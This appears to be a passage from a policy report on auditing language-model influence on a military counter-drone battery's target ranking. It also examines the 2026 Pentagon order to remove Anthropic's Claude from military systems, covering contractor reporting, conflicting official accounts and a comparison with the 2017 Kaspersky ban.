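| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New version of a part in *A(f)* | Check what the part now reads, then rerun the missions |
| New plugin, topic or permission that lets data into *A(f)* | Trace backward again from the function, then rerun the missions |
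| A setting that sends a request from *A(f)* to a language model | Withdraw the finding until the army reverses the setting |
| A different model behind the staff assistant | Record it, if nothing the assistant writes can reach *A(f)* |
| A new application that cannot write to *A(f)* | Add it to the graph |

The nearest official rule is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the semi-autonomous category includes weapons that prioritise targets but leave the choice to an operator, as the counter-drone battery does. After a weapon's first operational test, any change must be tested appropriately to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new "operating states", and a change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require a new operational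 test of the whole system.

The rule broadly covers "any further changes," but it can still miss an added language model. The battery might move from searching to tracking to ready-to-fire exactly as before, even though a language model now reorders the list, so testers could find no new operating state. A new model at brigade headquarters may not count as a change to the weapon. Much of the retesting also depends on instructions from the Pentagon's operational testing office, which may soon have much less money.

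Another passage in the directive comes closer to what an auditor needs. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in "data inputs". A new message topic would be such a change. But semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, so the rule would not apply to the battery. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may include planning software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the retesting rule would cover far more of the software in an influence path.

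The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the Pentagon's 2023 autonomous weapons directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. Press coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a new text, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check whether it is still in force.

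In the traditional security process, an official approves a system for a fixed period and reconsiders it after major changes. With continuous authorisation, the official instead approves a team's way of building and monitoring software, so the team can release updates without asking permission each time. This suits software that changes every week, and the team could add an automatic comparison of permissions and model settings to every release. Without that comparison, the monitoring would not flag a link to a language model if the link was authorised, and a security audit would not flag it either. Continuous authorisation also does not replace the directive's tests of how the weapon behaves.

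Either approach depends on someone monitoring the system after delivery. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but a team that doesn't monitor its system could miss every trigger in the table.

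### The cost of repeating the audit

Suppose the supplier updates the battery every two weeks, and each update has a 5% chance of creating an influence path. The chance that the original finding still holds after a year is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. It falls below half after about six months. With four updates a year, the chance would be 81% at the same 5%, but each update would be larger and therefore more likely to create a path. The 5% is invented, and an army could estimate its own figure by counting how often past updates created an influence path.

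If a full audit took six weeks, auditing every update would be unworkable, because the supplier would have released three more by the time the audit ended. Delaying updates until they are audited could also put people at risk, because a battery whose classifier cannot recognise a new kind of enemy drone may fail to protect those nearby.

The Pentagon has emphasized that second danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that approvers will issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*,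 also bars the armed services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had reissued the guidance, so the wording may have changed.

The rule on repeat reviews is reasonable if "configuration" and "material change" cover links. An army could define a material change as one that adds an arrow into *A(f)* or puts a general-purpose model in it. An update that only improved the classifier's recognition of a new drone could then go out within days, after an automatic comparison with the signed configuration and a short set of missions. An update that let the ranking software read a language model's text would have to wait for the reviewers. Under the memo, commanders should also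 benefit from approvals that other units have obtained. Reusing an approval is safe for this kind of finding only if the two batteries have matching signed configurations and receive data from the same kinds of sources.

Sometimes the army will need the second kind of update immediately because the drones are already approaching. It can install the update and record that the finding no longer applies. The gunners should then know that a language model may be affecting the order of their list, and the reviewers can examine the new path while the battery stays in service.

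## The 2026 order to remove Claude from US military systems

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to remove every Anthropic product from military systems, so they first had to find those products. The search is probably the largest public test so far of whether a military can find its links to a specific general-purpose model. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of what it found, so outsiders have to judge the search from leaked memos, lawyers' notes and interviews.

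The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations broke down in February.

### From the announcement to the deadline

Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February in a post on X. Most public information about the next steps comes from two news organisations that obtained internal memos. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* covers the first memo, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) covers the later ones.

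| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban and a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gives all commands 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies reissues the memo and restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | Not reported |
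| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to report all uses by 1 August | 1 September |

The scope changed along with the deadline. Hegseth's post barred companies that work with the US military from doing any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Davies's first memo applied to every Pentagon system and network. CBS News mentions nuclear weapons and missile defence among the systems that commanders had to consider, but this does not show that any of them contained Claude. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with no workable alternative.

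The April memo is almost identical to the March one but no longer describes Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week earlier, a judge had temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's two formal designations of the company as a risk, which may explain the change.

The order was slow to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force took seven weeks to produce an order of less than a page. The research laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180-day period, although it had contacted some of them earlier.

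Instructions also became vaguer as companies passed them on. In April, the drone manufacturer General Atomics issued its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), which mentioned removal "within 180 days" but did not give the date of the memo. Suppliers could not tell from the notice whether that meant 2 September or 29 September. General Atomics asked them to take "appropriate measures, as needed" and warned that it might check their compliance, but did not ask them to report anything.

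### How contractors reported

Contractors declared their own use of Anthropic products on an online form that Microsoft hosted. Press accounts do not mention anyone checking the answers against code or network traffic.

Many companies could not answer the form from their own records. Suppose the supplier of the counter-drone battery buys its airspace-schedule program from a small firm. That firm pays a second firm to extract flight times from emails, and the second firm sends the text to a third company's platform, which uses Claude. The supplier has no contract or key from Anthropic and may consider the schedule program ordinary office software.

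The army will learn about Claude only if all four companies answer correctly. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the army has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of finding out. If each company waits a week for an answer from the next one down, the three questions take 21 of the 23 days that the Air Force laboratory allowed between its letter and the reporting deadline.

*U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), from the law firm Taft, advised contractors to look for Claude inside other companies' online services, developer tools and AI assistants, as well as in their own direct calls. A search of the contractor's own code would find only the direct calls.

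Many of the requests relied on a procurement clause that takes effect when the government excludes a supplier as a security risk. A contractor must make a reasonable inquiry and report any covered use within three business days of identifying it. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, explained in March that a plan to deal with the problem must follow within ten business days, and that the duties extend to subcontractors at every level. As written, the clause covers the whole supply chain behind the airspace schedule.

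Contractors received very different questions. According to Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), some letters had a single checkbox, and at least one was worded so poorly that a contractor could arguably have ticked either answer. Other companies received long questionnaires about their subcontractors, their future plans, and whether anything they delivered was "powered by or integrated with" Anthropic technology. Some large contractors wrote their own forms, so a subcontractor with several customers might get several versions in a week.

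On one type of form, a subcontractor could either certify that a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its vendors had found no Anthropic products, or admit to using them and commit to removing them by a fixed date. A company that had searched carefully but could not get an answer from one vendor fitted neither option. The form should have had a third option, "undetermined", which is the verdict reviewers would give a function that depends on a sealed radar.

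The requests also differed in how much of a company they covered. The Air Force laboratory asked about Anthropic products anywhere in a contractor's systems, whereas the procurement clause concerns products used to perform the contract. A company that used Claude only to write job advertisements would have something to report under the first but probably not under the second. Adding up the answers would therefore not give a reliable count of military uses.

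Many questionnaires reminded contractors that a false statement to the government can be a crime. Mayer Brown therefore advised them to certify only what they had verified and to state their assumptions. This is also good advice for an audit, because "we checked these three programs and asked these five vendors" is more useful than an unexplained tick. A missing report may mean very little. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that contractors have no duty to remove the products or certify their absence until a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

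Even a complete set of forms would be only an inventory. Two companies that both declared "document summaries" might affect a target list very differently.

### Conflicting accounts of when use stopped

On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved to other companies' models. According to Vincent, he said the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". On 5 October, a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement.

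Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account, saying staff had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Sources also told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven, where analysts used it for intelligence work. The BBC report implies that this use was also recent but gives no dates.

The department's October statement could be true even if these sources are right, because staff may have stopped using Claude only days earlier. Michael's claim about Maven is harder to reconcile with them, but different parts of the military may have switched at different times. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps colonel said as early as March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. "Transitioned" could also mean that a new model had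 become the default while Claude was still available, or Davies may have granted exemptions.

Neither side's account is enough to settle the matter. Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to make the transition look quick. Some of the BBC's sources, who included former officials and contractors, may have described an arrangement that had since changed. Michael's 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what he counted. If a hundred systems used Claude and ninety had switched, the other ten could still have accounted for most of the requests.

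Dated records from each installation of Maven would have settled the question. An auditor would have needed the setting that made Claude available, the date an administrator turned it off, and the number of requests to Claude each day from June to October. A request in late September would have proved Michael wrong about that installation. If complete logs from every installation showed no requests to Claude since June, the BBC's sources would have been wrong about recent use in Maven, though Claude could still have been used elsewhere.

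Anthropic may not have been able to supply those records. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, which suggests that the company had little access to the installed copies. Palantir and whoever ran the classified servers would be better sources. An auditor with a security clearance, perhaps from the Government Accountability Office, could have examined their logs and published only the date of the last request.

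An auditor could tell from logs whether anyone was using Claude, but not whether the military had removed it. To confirm removal, the auditor would also have to check the servers' storage and backups for an idle copy.

The courts gave people a reason to keep removal reversible. According to Harris and Cho (2026), in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a California judge struck down one of the two designations on 27 August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, which let the Pentagon continue to enforce the removal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree.

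Michael has since given a narrower description. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not do so for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. Unlike his October statement, this does not rule out other uses. The quotation comes from a second-hand account, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so it is weak evidence that the Pentagon has kept or resumed using Claude.

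### Searching for one company's models

The order required a much easier search than an audit for general-purpose models would. Searchers knew the supplier's name and could look for it in contracts, invoices, credentials and network addresses. A full audit would also have to cover other suppliers, as well as open-weight models that an engineer can download without a contract or an API key.

The Pentagon was adding other models while it removed Claude. By 1 May it had agreed to the use of AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Palantir's Alex Karp said in March that the company's products would probably be integrated with other language models, Bloomberg Government reported in *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). By September, Maven users were comparing ChatGPT and Grok.

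Replacing one general-purpose model with another does not make a system narrow. If the language model at the battery's brigade headquarters had been Claude, the brigade could have complied with the order by installing Grok on the same server and giving the staff assistant a new key. The reviewers' graph would have had the same arrows, and a wrong flight time could still have hidden a hostile drone from the gunner.

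The BBC's sources said users fed data from Maven into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets, and that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. If a unit continued both tasks with a new model, that model could influence which targets a commander considered. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March that Claude had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. That limits what the model could do by itself, but a commander can still act on a mistaken brief.

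A new model also makes new mistakes, and Kahn worried that people would keep looking out for Claude's instead.

The order removed some links to Claude, at least for a time. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that an official told Reuters staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some of the work Claude used to do, such as searching large datasets. For those tasks, the order had the effect an auditor would want from cutting a link in the graph, although the official considered it a waste.

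The order also covered things that an audit of links could ignore, such as code a model wrote before the last acceptance test. Two people told Reuters that several of Maven's prompts and workflows were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software (Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026)). Taft warned that contractors might have to disclose or undo the use of Claude in software they had built for the Pentagon. Anyone looking for such use could not find it in live network traffic and would need the developers' records.

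### Why slow removal is a poor measure of the search

The Pentagon took more than seven months to announce that it had stopped using Claude. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that it could not find its own links to the model. Most of the public evidence suggests that people knew where Claude was and found it hard, or were unwilling, to give it up.

Before the ban, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official as saying that separating from the company would be an "enormous pain". According to the Air Force Times report, some staff delayed the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.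 To make such plans, these people must have known about at least some of their own uses of Claude.

Approving the replacements may also have caused delay. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing another model is simple, but the military has to undo each integration separately and put the new model through security reviews. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If Michael is right that Maven had switched months before September, its replacement took far less time. A weapons tester should find out why. The change of model may have needed less certification than a whole new system, or the military may have shortened the tests.

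The public evidence therefore does not show how good the search was. A better measure would be the number of uses it missed, which the Pentagon could have estimated by searching twice in different ways. Suppose contractors declare 80 uses of Claude and a separate scan of code, credentials and network logs finds 60, with 48 on both lists. The scan found 48 of the 80 declared uses, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all uses, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different uses, so about eight are on neither list.

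This estimate will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same uses. For example, both could miss the platform at the end of the airspace-schedule chain, because the supplier may not know about it and the army cannot scan the computer where the calls to Claude start. Even so, a rough estimate of the missed uses would have been far more informative than the statement that use had ceased.

### The Kaspersky order of 2017

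The US government had issued a similar order nine years earlier. On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 30 days to identify security products from the Russian company Kaspersky Lab and 60 days to prepare a plan for removing them. After 90 days, agencies had to begin carrying out the plan unless the department told them otherwise (Thompson Hine, *Department of Homeland Security Bans Use of Russian Security Software*, 2017).

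The separate deadline for identification made the search easier to check. By 13 October 2017 each agency should have had a list that an auditor could test before removal began. Press accounts of the Pentagon's 2026 memos mention only a deadline for removal. The Air Force laboratory set separate deadlines for the two steps, but only for its own contractors. Once a company has removed Claude, an auditor will find it much harder to establish whether the company's original report was complete.

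The two orders also involved different kinds of products. Antivirus software normally runs on the computer it protects, so an administrator can look for its files or check the list of installed programs. A contractor's computer may contain no trace of Claude if a vendor's server calls the model. The Kaspersky order covered products that agencies received indirectly, so it raised the problem of hidden suppliers too. But its title refers to Kaspersky-branded products, and CISA's *BOD 17-01* notes that the order had exceptions. The Air Force laboratory's letter covered all products and services from Anthropic and its affiliates, and a Claude model inside another company's product may not carry Anthropic's brand.
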